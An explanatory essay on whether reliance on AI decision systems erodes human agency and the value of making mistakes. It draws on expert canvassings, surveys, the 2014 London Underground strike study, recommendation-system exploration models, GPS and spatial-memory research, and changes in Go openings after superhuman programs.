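# Human agency and the right to err under growing dependence on AI decision systems

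## The argument, its steps and its terms

Human agency is people's capacity to make choices and act on them effectively. Since software began to recommend routes, films, loans and treatments, researchers and users have asked what happens to that capacity when a machine does more of the choosing. The machine is usually an AI decision system, which is software that ranks, recommends or makes choices by optimising some measure, such as travel time or the chance that a borrower repays.

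Part of the debate is about mistakes. A good system spares people many of them, which sounds like a plain gain. The worry is that it also removes choices that look wrong by the system's measure and turn out well, and that after enough years of good advice people lose both the habit and the skill of choosing differently. Laid out in steps, the argument goes:

1. People hand more and more of their choices to systems that optimise a measure.
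2. Relying on these systems reduces both the occasions on which people choose otherwise and their ability to do so.
3. Some of the choices lost in this way would have been non-optimal by the system's measure and yet good.
4. The errors that people avoid by relying on the systems do not make up for this loss.

A choice is non-optimal if it scores below the best available option on a stated measure, given what was known at the time. A bet at bad odds is therefore non-optimal even if it wins.

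Step 1 has a good deal of evidence behind it, though usage figures overstate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. That count includes people who hand over very little, such as someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph. Step 2 combines two claims, that people have fewer occasions to use a skill and that they lose the skill itself. A driver who follows the satnav every day has fewer occasions to choose a different road but may still read a map well. If the driver loses that skill too, this is deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the practice that kept it up. Reliance can then become dependence, which means it is hard or impossible to reverse.

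A handful of real cases would establish step 3. Step 4 is the most open to objection. Most errors, such as a wrong dose, a missed payment or a scan that wasn't rechecked, do no good. A critic can accept everything in steps 1 to 3 and still argue that people are far better off if a system prevents a thousand of these errors for every beneficial one it also prevents. The balance probably also differs between drug doses and holidays, so any single verdict on step 4 is suspect.

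### How a worse choice can turn out well

In an invented example, a gardener has one empty bed and an app that recommends whichever crop has the highest expected harvest by weight. The app recommends runner beans, with an expected harvest of 9 kilograms, over tomatoes, with 5. She plants tomatoes. Her choice could turn out well in five ways, some of which support the argument more than others.

A gardener who plants tomatoes when the app recommends beans might simply be lucky. In a freakishly hot summer, she could harvest 12 kilograms of tomatoes when beans would have shrivelled. People like to tell this kind of story about ignoring advice, but by itself it doesn't support a right to err. If a hundred gardeners made the same choice in a hundred different summers, they would average 5 kilograms, compared with 9 for beans, and the few with large harvests would be the ones telling the story.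 Gardeners who follow the app have lucky summers too. So would gardeners who chose by tossing a coin, and nobody thinks people lose something precious when they stop tossing coins. A defender of error has to point to something other than luck.

The measure may miss something. Perhaps her children eat tomatoes straight off the plant and leave beans on the plate, a difference that doesn't show up in kilograms. Or perhaps she knows that the brick wall behind the bed holds the day's heat, and the app has no field for walls. In both cases the tomatoes were the right choice by her reckoning and a mistake only by the app's. This is the most down-to-earth support for step 3. The obvious reply is that the measure can be fixed by letting her tell the app about the wall and the children. That works to the extent that people can put what they value and know into words, and will make the effort to do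 so.

Discovery comes from exploration, which means trying an option that looks worse today to learn whether it is better. Suppose the 5 kilograms is an average over two possibilities: a 30% chance that the bed suits tomatoes and yields 12 kilograms every year, and a 70% chance that it yields 2. By planting tomatoes, she loses 4 kilograms on average in the first season. If the bed suits them, she gains 3 kilograms over beans in every later season, and if it doesn't, she goes back to beans. Her expected gain is therefore 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 kilograms per later season, and by the fifth it totals 4.5 kilograms, which exceeds the initial loss. A gardener who is moving house next spring does better with beans, because she won't have the later seasons to make up that loss.

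An app that planned over ten seasons would have made the same calculation and recommended tomatoes itself, so discovery is an argument only against systems that optimise for the short run. But her neighbours can learn from her tomatoes without running the experiment themselves, so an experiment that is not worth the risk for her may still be worth it for the street as a whole.

Making mistakes also gives people practice, though this benefit comes more slowly. If a gardener's tomatoes fail, she may work out that she planted them too early. After several summers of this, she can look at a bed and judge it. That skill improves her later choices only if she needs her own judgment one day, because her gardening app is wrong, doesn't cover her question, or is no longer available. She also has to be able to learn from the mistake, and many mistakes give no clear feedback, while some are too big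 to learn from.

Finally, she may value having chosen for herself. Even if the beans would have done better and she learned nothing, it is still her garden, planted as she decided, and many people would see some value in that, as John Stuart Mill did in his defence of liberty. This value doesn't depend on the harvest, so it is hard to refute, but it is just as hard to weigh against kilograms of beans.

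Practice and self-direction are reasons to let people choose for themselves, and mistakes are a side effect of choosing. Defenders of error tend to overlook this. The gardener gets both practice and self-direction when she thinks the matter through and plants the beans. If people could do their own choosing with fewer mistakes, neither consideration would give a reason to object.

### Autonomy, paternalism and two rights to err

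Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and judgments. Agency is the capacity to choose and act effectively, and people can have either without much of the other. If a seed company secretly pays for its place in the app's ranking, the gardener can still choose seeds and grow them, so her agency is intact, but the judgment behind her choice is less her own. A bedridden patient with settled wishes and nobody to carry them out has autonomy but little agency.

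Autonomy doesn't require making every decision yourself. A gardener who finds planning dull and leaves it to an app so she can spend the evening with friends is living by her own values. Handing over choices, as step 1 describes, is therefore not a loss in itself.

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy slightly differently, as a capacity for self-rule with two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. Both depend on competence, which consists of understanding, planning and self-regulation. The scheme fits step 2 well, because reliance supposedly reduces both opportunity and ability.

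Most of their evidence on decision-making concerns competence. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It shows people letting a choice go by, which is some way short of losing the ability to make it. Another study they cite, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. A correlation like that can't settle whether the tools weaken thinking or whether people who think less critically reach for the tools more. (Evidence from doctors bears more directly on lost ability.)

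Bengio and colleagues are cautious about the larger question. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for work on people and AI, and long-term studies are scarce. They call the idea that individual losses could add up to society-wide effects "highly speculative". They also describe a problem with any remedy that is a small version of the dispute over step 4. People delegate because it is convenient, so forcing them to work without AI deprives them of its benefits and goes against what they want.

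*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and informed consent, is mainly concerned with authenticity. It argues that people under hidden influence mistake behaviour prompted by a device for their own idea. It adds that people's ability to make ethical decisions could also erode as active choice shrinks. The claim about ethical decisions is a conjecture about step 2.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. An app that recommends beans does not interfere, because the gardener can ignore it, but an app that refuses to order tomato seed does. An app that lists tomatoes on page nine falls in between, and much real software works that way. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when a system may constrain, redirect or resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term good. It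 leaves that question open, as well as whether the individual, her community, the company or a democratic institution has the standing to define flourishing.

The "right to err" has two senses, and discussions slide between them. In the first sense it is a claim not to be stopped from making an unwise choice, and its natural opponent is the paternalist. In the second it is a claim not to be punished for an honest mistake, such as ticking the wrong box on a benefit form. A state can grant either without the other. It can let people ruin themselves and then hold them to every penny, or it can forgive every slip while preventing most of them. (A right to a human decision, the claim that a person and not a machine decides certain matters about you, is different again.)

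The four steps bear mostly on the first sense, the right not to be stopped, and they show how little that right may protect. Nobody stops a driver from switching off the satnav, but the driver can still gradually lose the ability to find the way without it. If step 2 is true, a purely legal protection would miss this loss.

### Where the wording comes from

The pairing of "human autonomy and agency" with dependence on "networked artificial intelligence" comes from a question that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Elon University put to technologists, executives, policy people and academics in the summer of 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports the answers of 979 of them. The question first stated that analysts expect people to become "even more dependent" on such AI by 2030. It then asked whether AI will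 mostly enhance human capacities and leave most people better off than in 2018, or lessen autonomy and agency so much that most people will not be better off. Of the respondents, 63% chose the first outcome and 37% the second.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The canvassers wrote step 1 into the question as a premise. They also tied the loss of autonomy to the overall balance of good and bad, so someone who expected autonomy to shrink but people to be better off anyway had no answer that fit. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said he was confident that both would happen. The 63% therefore include some people who expect the loss, and Anderson and colleagues report that most of the experts, hopeful or not, worried about the long-term effect on what makes people human. The 979 respondents are the invited people who chose to reply, so they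 don't represent any wider group, and Anderson and colleagues call the exercise "non-scientific". Canvassing is a good way to collect arguments, and this one collected hundreds.

Several of them correspond to steps in the argument. Baratunde Thurston, a futurist and former digital director of The Onion, expected algorithms to choose people's breakfast, morning workout and route to work: "We won't be more autonomous; we will be more automated". Thomas Schneider of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications thought AI would help people live more safely and healthily, but he saw the biggest danger in growing pressure to live as "the system" says is best. He attributed this pressure to recommendations, rankings and social competition, none of which forbids anything. Charles Ess, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, addressed the loss of ability. He argued that convenience almost always erodes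 skill, above all the skill of judgment, and his worst fear was that people would forget such capacities had ever existed. That dependence would be hard to escape, because people don't try to recover a skill they have never heard of.

Many of the complaints in the 2018 answers, though, are about other things. Thurston blamed the pursuit of profit and wished for a mapping app that would plot the most beautiful commute instead of the fastest. That app would have a better goal and a kinder owner but would still choose the route, so his objection there is to control by the systems' owners. Lane Jennings, a former managing editor of the *World Future Review*, worried that driverless cars and pilotless aircraft would be faster and safer while they worked but would leave people helpless if they failed. The publisher Dave Burstein worried about biased decisions, such as a sentencing system that keeps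 someone in jail longer because their father left home.

A system that belonged to its user, never broke down and treated everybody fairly would remove the worries about owners' control, fragility and bias. All four steps of the argument about error would still stand, because even this system would optimise a measure and its user might still stop choosing. The worries do overlap with the argument in places. For example, lost skill makes a breakdown dangerous. And Tom Slee, a product manager at the software company SAP, pointed out that optimising decisions about health care or work performance requires constant data on how people live, so that lifestyle choices become inputs to the score. A person in that position might start making choices to improve the score, whoever owns it.

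No one in the 2018 report's chapter on human agency defends mistakes outright. Alan Mutter, a former Silicon Valley chief executive who taught at Berkeley, comes closest with an argument from discovery. He fears surrendering exploration and experiment to "tools that hew to the rules but can't color outside the lines". His examples were computers that select the president or decide whether you need a new hip, though the second rather weakens his argument, since few patients want their hip treatment to be an experiment. Elsewhere in the report, Marina Gorbis of the Institute for the Future argued that programmed environments standardise people and strip "serendipity and ambiguity" out of their dealings with each other. *We May Lose Our Human Unpredictability* (Tauchnitz, 2025), an essay for a later Elon University project, links a similar loss to freedom and authenticity. Unpredictability alone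 is hard to defend, because choosing at random would restore it. Serendipity is valuable when somebody notices the accident and learns from it, or when it serves a value that the system's measure of success left out.

The hopeful respondents were blunter about error. Michael Wollowski, a computer scientist at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, looked forward to technology as a guardian angel that lets people do things knowing it can "save us from stupidity". The self-driving cars he envisioned would also permit only what they can control, which is somewhat paternalistic. David Cake of Electronic Frontiers Australia made the stronger point that machine learning could greatly reduce human error where it does real damage, and could bring good, tailored advice to people who have none. Without that advice, those people have to guess, so a fair assessment of step 4 must include them.

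### Later soundings

The Pew and Elon team returned to the subject in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked whether by 2035 designers will build smart machines and systems so that people can easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of 540 experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. This doesn't show that pessimism had grown from the 37% of 2018, because the sample was again nonrandom and the question had changed from whether people will be better off to whether they will be in control.

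Pessimists about human control of AI commonly said that powerful owners have little incentive to share control, that the systems are too complex for users to steer, and that people like convenience too much to try. Only the point about convenience clearly belongs to the argument about error. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, illustrated that point by saying that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't.

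On the other side, many expected regulation, market pressure and better digital literacy to protect users. Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, raised a fundamental objection to step 2. He argued that people's agency will shift and that "new kinds of decisions will be possible". The gardener who no longer chooses her crops may spend the time designing a terrace. If so, judging how much agency people have lost requires counting the choices they have taken on as well as those they have given up.

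*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. Pew recruited its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, and the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it is used, up from 55% a year earlier. Asked what AI will do to people's ability to make difficult decisions, 40% expected it to get worse and 19% expected it to get better, while the rest were neutral, unsure or did not answer. About half (51%) were very or extremely concerned that people will become less able to do things on their own, and 21% were that concerned that people will miss out because they are reluctant to use AI.

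These figures are solid evidence of what Americans fear, but not that the fear is correct, since respondents have no special insight into what AI will do to other people's judgment. They do show that the worry extends well beyond the experts who answer canvassings. Among those who rated the risks of AI as high, the most common reason, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections. One woman in her thirties wrote that overcoming hardships is "essential to forming our character", which summarizes the case from practice. Yet 73% of the sample would let AI help at least a little with their daily tasks, though only 13% would let it help a lot. Kennedy and colleagues did not ask which tasks people would keep for themselves.

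## What commuters learned from the London Underground strike of 2014

Discovery is probably the easiest to measure of the five ways a worse-looking choice can turn out well, provided that something pushes many people off their usual option at once. A strike by London Underground workers did this in 2014. It began on the evening of Tuesday 4 February, in protest at a plan to close ticket offices, and lasted 48 hours. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. The others stayed open, so many commuters could still take the Tube but not by their normal route. Every station was open again by Friday morning, so commuters could go back to their old routes if they wanted to.

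In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) asked how many people did not go back to their usual routes after the strike. They used records from Oyster cards, the rechargeable cards used to pay for about 80% of journeys. Each card has its own number, so the records show where and when the same person entered and left the network on each day from 19 January to 15 February. The published study covers nearly 100,000 commuters, according to Ormerod's 2017 newspaper column *Mind the gap*. An earlier working paper (Larcom and colleagues, 2015) follows 18,113 people who travelled between 7 and 10 in the morning on every normal working day of the period and on at least one of the two strike days.

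Larcom and colleagues compared changes in the habits of commuters affected by the strike with changes among those it had not affected. A before-and-after comparison of the affected commuters alone would have been misleading, because people change their routes for many reasons, and someone selected for perfectly regular habits can only become less regular. It was hard to tell who had been affected, because the cards don't record where people change trains. The researchers tried three definitions of "affected": commuters who departed from their usual journey during the strike, those whose usual entry or exit station closed, and those whose strike-day journeys were much longer or shorter than normal.

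By every definition, affected commuters were less likely to use their old route after the strike. One comparison covered 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before it. On Friday 14 February, a week after the stations reopened, the share of affected commuters using a different entry or exit station was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher than the share among the rest.

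Larcom and colleagues think the true figure is near 5.4 points, the estimate for commuters who departed from their usual journey, because the other definitions put some affected people in the comparison group, which shrinks the difference. But their preferred definition selects people by their own behaviour, and someone who readily tries another station during a strike may be readier to switch in any case. The closed-station definition avoids this problem because commuters had no say in which stations closed, and it gives 2.6 points. The true figure seems most likely to be somewhere between the two.

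The records also end a day after that Friday, so they don't show how many commuters kept their new route permanently. Some seem to have made a considered choice. One person who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations for a while, and then settled on Elverson Road. But people drift back to their old habits after some forced trials. *Channel Adoption Pathways and Post-Adoption Behavior* (2025), a study of retail customers, found that shoppers who first bought online because of COVID-19 or a promotion later spent a larger share in physical shops than shoppers who had moved online unprompted.

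### Who gained, and who paid

Commuters learned most from the strike where the Tube map was most distorted. The map shows the order of stations along each line but not the distances between them, and across the network the correlation between mapped and real distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the 20-second train ride between them. For each station, Larcom and colleagues compared the mapped and real distances to every other station within 2 kilometres. Affected commuters who lived in or travelled to areas that the map badly distorts were less likely to return to their old route. This pattern is clear when "affected" is defined by station closures, but patchy when it is defined by journey times.

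Slow trains had a similar effect. Between stations, trains on the Hammersmith & City line averaged 15 kilometres an hour, against 40 on the Central line. Among people who used a single line, those on slower lines tended to switch more, although only some of the tests were statistically significant. Both results suggest that commuters lacked information they could have picked up by trying another way to work.

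During the strike, the affected commuters' journeys took 4.5 minutes longer each way. Afterwards, their journeys were about 1% shorter relative to the comparison group's, or roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. A few people saved several minutes, while a large majority saved nothing. Larcom and colleagues concluded that the time gained exceeded the time lost, assuming that about 5% of affected commuters had found a better route and would use it for four years. In their summary for VoxEU, an economics site, they acknowledge that the other 95% only suffered delays.

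The conclusion does not depend on the savings lasting the full four years. The four delayed journeys added 18 minutes in total for each affected person, and at 40 seconds a day the group recovers that time in 27 working days. The 40-second estimate is less certain. Under the closed-station definition, the saving is about half as large. Under the definition that Larcom and colleagues prefer, more than half of the gap comes from the comparison group's journeys becoming slower after the strike. Even at half the saving, the group would recover the lost time within about three months, if the new habits lasted that long.

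The calculation covers only time spent on the network by people who kept using it, so it leaves out anyone who cycled or stayed at home, as well as any cost to businesses. It also adds up minutes across people regardless of who gained or lost them. Economists call an outcome like this an improvement if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if, as here, they did not.

### What one trial is worth

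The gardener's reasoning about tomatoes also applies to commuters, who can make up the loss from a trial much faster. Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes. Another route, which she has never tried, takes 24 minutes with probability 1/4 and 34 minutes with probability 3/4. Its average time is 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 34 = 31.5 minutes. If she cares only about tomorrow, trying it is a non-optimal choice because it takes 1.5 minutes longer on average.

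If the new route takes 34 minutes, however, she loses only 4 minutes, because she goes back to the old one the next day. If it takes 24, she keeps it and saves 6 minutes a day, or 1,200 minutes over 200 working days. Her expected gain is 0.25 × 1,200 − 0.75 × 4 = 297 minutes, or nearly five hours. On average, she breaks even on the second day.

Real journey times vary, so one ride may not be enough for her to be sure. If she needed ten trial days, she would lose an average of 15 minutes in total during the trial, but would still expect to gain 270 minutes over the 200 days. Three times out of four, however, she arrives late and learns only that her usual route was better, which may be why so few people bother.

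Commuters may be right not to look for a new route if searching is enough of a nuisance. Larcom and colleagues valued a saving of 40 seconds a day for four years at £380. A commuter who was searching sensibly would therefore have to dislike trying the most promising new route so much that she would refuse to do it for one day for less than £380. The researchers found this implausible and concluded that people experiment too little.

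The £380 estimate is generous, because forty seconds a day over four years comes to ten or eleven hours, which values a commuter's time at roughly £35 an hour. A quarter of that rate would still imply a payment of about £95 for one unfamiliar journey, which is a lot, so the conclusion still holds. The published abstract is slightly more cautious than the working paper's, with the claim that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

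The study supports step 3 of the argument about error, since some choices that looked worse to commuters turned out to be better, but it poses a problem for the rest of the argument. These commuters had been free to try other routes every working day for years, and they hadn't. Leaving people alone does not guarantee discovery, so it would be a mistake to compare users of AI with imaginary people who regularly test alternatives. The commuters tried other routes because their choices were restricted. Willems, in a University of Cambridge statement on the study, suggested that people should perhaps not mind too much that "others sometimes take decisions for us".

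That is a large conclusion to draw from a strike that delayed nearly everybody and that nobody called for the commuters' benefit. Commuters also had a gentler remedy in Transport for London's online journey planner, which already gave travel times for alternative routes. A commuter who followed it could have saved many of the same minutes without experimenting. Judged by travel time alone, the old route was therefore an error that software could have corrected, which supports the critics at step 4.

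The planner would have been less help to commuters who cared about more than speed. One commuter told the BBC that walking from Liverpool Street was "a refreshing change from the horrors of the Circle Line" and that he might switch permanently. A tool that ranks routes by speed would not recommend a walk for being pleasant.

### When an app does the exploring

Larcom and colleagues proposed that journey-planning apps could nudge travellers to experiment more. An app could also share the results, so that others learn from one person's trial. If a thousand commuters make the same 30-minute journey, only one has to try the unknown route. The trial adds an average of 1.5 minutes to that person's journey, and from the next day everybody can expect to save 1.5 minutes. Commuters acting independently would either repeat the experiment hundreds of times or, more likely, never run it.

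Someone has to try an untested option before others can learn from the result, and most people would rather someone else did it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, modelled how the operator of a recommendation system can address this problem. In their model, users arrive one at a time, choose once between two options and never return. Only the operator sees how earlier choices turned out. The operator wants the best average result across all users, while each user wants the best result for herself.

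In their example, option A gives every user the same score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, so its average is 2. Option B's score lies between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. The first user picks A because its average is higher. If the operator publishes the result, the next user will try B only if A scored below 0, which has a 1 in 6 chance. The other 5 times in 6, she and everyone after her will choose A, and B will go untested even if it would have scored 5.

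Now suppose the operator keeps A's score private and recommends B to the second user whenever A scored below 1, and the user knows this rule. If she is told "B", she can infer that A's score lies between −1 and 1. It then averages 0, the same as she expects from B, so she loses nothing on average by following the advice. The chance that B is tried is now 1 in 3, twice what it was before.

If the operator recommends B to the third user, it may be because the second user tried B and it proved better, or because A scored a little over 1 and she is the one who will test B. She can't tell which, but the advice is worth following because B may already have proved better. By mixing tests with sound recommendations in this way, the operator can get B tried across a wider and wider range of cases. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who end up with the worse option stays below a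 fixed limit, however many users there are.

Waze, a navigation app that learns about traffic from its users' phones, has done something similar. Kremer and colleagues report that its president and co-founder acknowledged that the app sometimes recommends a road because it has no information about that road. They say that the company must be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers.

*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) notes that a user who explores "typically suffers all the downside", while the benefit goes to many later users. This is less unfair when the explorer will use the same roads again. A daily commuter who tests a road shares in the benefit from the next morning, but a visitor on the way to a hospital appointment loses ten minutes solely for other drivers' benefit.

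It is harder to say whether the explorers agreed to this, though in the model they more or less did. Every user knows the operator's rule and follows the advice because, given what she knows, it is worth following, much as a patient may join a drug trial without knowing which treatment she will get. Kremer and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if users have no idea of their place in the queue. Each user is then as likely as any other to be the one who tests a road rather than one of the many who benefit, so the policy that is best for the average user also gives her the best expected outcome.

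A founder's remark in an online video does not give real drivers notice, and a driver who believes that the app always shows the fastest known road has not agreed to test one. The method also depends on withholding some information from users. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), an overview of this research, says the method is feasible because the operator has more information than any one user. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) offers a milder version, which shows each person genuine results from earlier users, but only from a selection fixed in advance, so that different people see different evidence and try different things. This version relies on weaker assumptions about how rational people are.

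For route choice, it seems cheap to be honest: the app could label a road as untested and ask for volunteers, or pay them. Kremer and colleagues note that an operator with money to spend should use it to persuade an early user to explore. In the commuting example, the trial adds 1.5 minutes on average, worth less than 40 pence at £15 an hour. Consent would be much more expensive where a failed trial does serious harm, but the case for asking is also much stronger there.

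A well-designed app might therefore explore more than its users would. But it would judge routes by its own measure, so it would find faster roads more readily than pleasanter ones. An app that guides commuters across a whole city can also reduce the variety of what people try, a separate problem that is clearer among Go players.

### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

A driver who relies on an app for every new route has little need to learn the city. Researchers have studied for some years whether drivers lose the ability to find their own way, which is a question about step 2. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Those with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it.

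People with a poor sense of direction have good reason to use GPS, so Dahmani and Bohbot retested some of the drivers three years later. Those who had since used GPS more showed a steeper decline. This design is better because it tracks change within the same people. But only 13 drivers came back, and nobody had assigned them to use GPS more or less, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the decline.

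A meta-analysis by Laura Miola and colleagues pooled a larger body of research on GPS and navigation and found a smaller association. Hedrih (2024), in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, reports that heavier users knew their surroundings slightly less well and had a poorer sense of direction. The analysis found no significant link with wayfinding, the ability to get to a destination. According to Asianet Newsable, Miola and colleagues stressed that the correlations were weak and suggested that people with weaker navigation skills may also be more likely to rely on devices.

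For *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults to examine whether growing up with GPS harms people's ability to navigate. The results were consistent with harm to younger adults' navigation abilities and with more anxiety about finding their way. However, participants rated their own sense of direction, and younger and older adults differ in many ways besides their use of GPS.

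*How is GPS used?*, a study that reviews this literature, notes that people who depend more on GPS tend to explore their surroundings less. It is again unclear which causes which, since less curious people may rely on GPS more. Together, the studies are consistent with a modest loss of knowledge about places, but they give little reason to think that most drivers can no longer get home without GPS.

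Even if GPS were proven to weaken spatial memory, the loss might not matter. The Map Room's *GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory* (2022), a sceptical blog post on Dahmani and Bohbot's study, remarks that people naturally become less able to do without a tool the more they rely on it. Most people can't navigate by the stars and don't miss the skill. If a driver always has a phone, forgetting the back streets frees some memory for other things.

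This reply works for skills with a single use that a machine has taken over completely, but knowing a city has other uses. Someone who knows that two stations are a short walk apart can think of a route that no app has offered her, or notice when the app's suggestion is silly. Many Tube commuters lacked this knowledge before the strike, because they had either lost it by relying on a paper map or never had it.

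The reply also assumes that the tool will stay as good and as cheap as it is now. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population in which people copy one another's decisions about whether to use AI, and lose skill while they use it. When the benefit of AI rises briefly and falls back, most people return to working without it. But when the rise lasts long enough, they keep using AI after the extra benefit has gone, because their unaided work has become worse, which was hidden while the tool was at its best. How far this applies to drivers depends on how quickly someone who has relied on a satnav for twenty years can learn a city again.

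## Variety of choice among Go players and scientists who use AI

When many people take advice from similar AI systems, each person may make better choices while the group tries fewer things. They may not notice this, because their individual results have improved. Researchers have looked for this pattern among professional Go players and among scientists.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. Records of professional games go back centuries, and programs can now grade every move in them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, its most famous move of the match. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so professionals could not practise with it, but Leela, a strong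 program that anyone could use, came out in February 2017.

### Better moves and newer ones

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They graded each move by using a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. They called a move novel if nobody in the record had played it after the same sequence, and they counted a game as more novel the earlier its first novel move appeared.

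Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also departed from known sequences of moves more often and earlier, and novel moves became associated with better play. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe two related studies. In one, the quality of moves was roughly level until early 2017, then rose by half a percentage point of winning chance within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. The other followed South Korean players who had no access to the new programs while they were in the army. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did, which is strong evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

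Go players had followed tradition closely for decades until AI led them to depart from it. This counts against the expectation that good advice ends experimentation.

### Whether openings have converged

Players' moves can become more novel but less varied, for example if every player drops a dozen old openings for the same new one.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the variety of corner patterns, or joseki, in Go, defining each pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board. It found 80,952 different patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up between 8% and 13% of those played. After Leela's release, the share of the top four rose to 37%. The new favourite had almost never appeared before, and it soon accounted for 18.7% of all patterns played. The chance that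 two corners picked at random from a year's games had the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals started, and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth started. Choi and colleagues suggest that using the programs' recommendations takes expertise, because the programs don't explain them and a player who copies a move still has to know how to follow it up. So the narrowing doesn't seem to come from laziness. The new patterns were also better balanced between the two sides, as joseki are meant to be. And the players spent less time on the openings and more on the later stages, which nobody can prepare for.

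Choi and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on the years before 2017 being stable, but those years appear less stable in a longer record. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured the variety of the first two moves in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Since the Second World War, variety had peaked in the early 1980s, and it reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. The arrival of the programs coincided with a moderate increase in variety and a burst of change in 2018, after which the pace of change returned to its earlier level. Beheim connects the long decline with a shift in players' social networks from many small groups to a few very large ones, in which a good idea spreads quickly and replaces its alternatives.

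The two studies measure different things, and both could be right. Eight two-move openings cover 90% of the games in Beheim's collection, so a player can start as players did in 1990 and still follow a program's line in the corner soon after. Beheim also found that one large family of openings branched out widely in the internet years, then lost branches once the programs came. Most likely, better-connected players had already narrowed the broad choices, and the programs then narrowed the detailed ones much faster. It is uncertain how much of the second change the programs caused, since players got them over the same internet. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, warns that any account blaming AI has to separate the effects of the model from those of the channels through which it arrived.

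It is also unclear whether the players lost anything. Later programs that learned without any human games settled on many of the same opening families as people had, so players may be converging on moves because the moves are good. Other evidence suggests that play after the opening has become richer. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on each other, and reports that today's professionals sustain more tightly connected positions than their predecessors did, closer to those of the programs. This makes play more difficult, not necessarily more varied, but it is consistent with players having shifted their effort to later in the game.

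According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Lee Sedol regards Go as an art form that players have lost to imitation, and many fans find the new openings repetitive. Winning chances don't measure that kind of value. The same report says that women whom the elite training groups had excluded can now study with a teacher as strong as anyone's, a benefit that winning chances also don't measure.

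Chess players have had superhuman programs for longer than Go players. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of an online chess platform, found that groups of players who had used more AI analysis played a less diverse set of openings. Players who use more analysis may also differ from others in other ways, so the researchers compared the days just before and after changes to the platform, with changes unrelated to AI as controls. In a survey of chess experts' opinions for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences of style.

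### When the second-best move is the better choice

The more people converge on the same choices, the more rewarding it becomes to choose differently. Suppose a chess engine gives White an expected score of 55% after its first choice and 53% after its second, assuming that Black replies about as well as the engine would. If Black has memorised replies to the first move but hasn't studied the second, Black's mistakes may easily be worth more than the 2 points White gives up. The second move is then the better choice despite its lower score, because the score doesn't account for what the opponent has studied.

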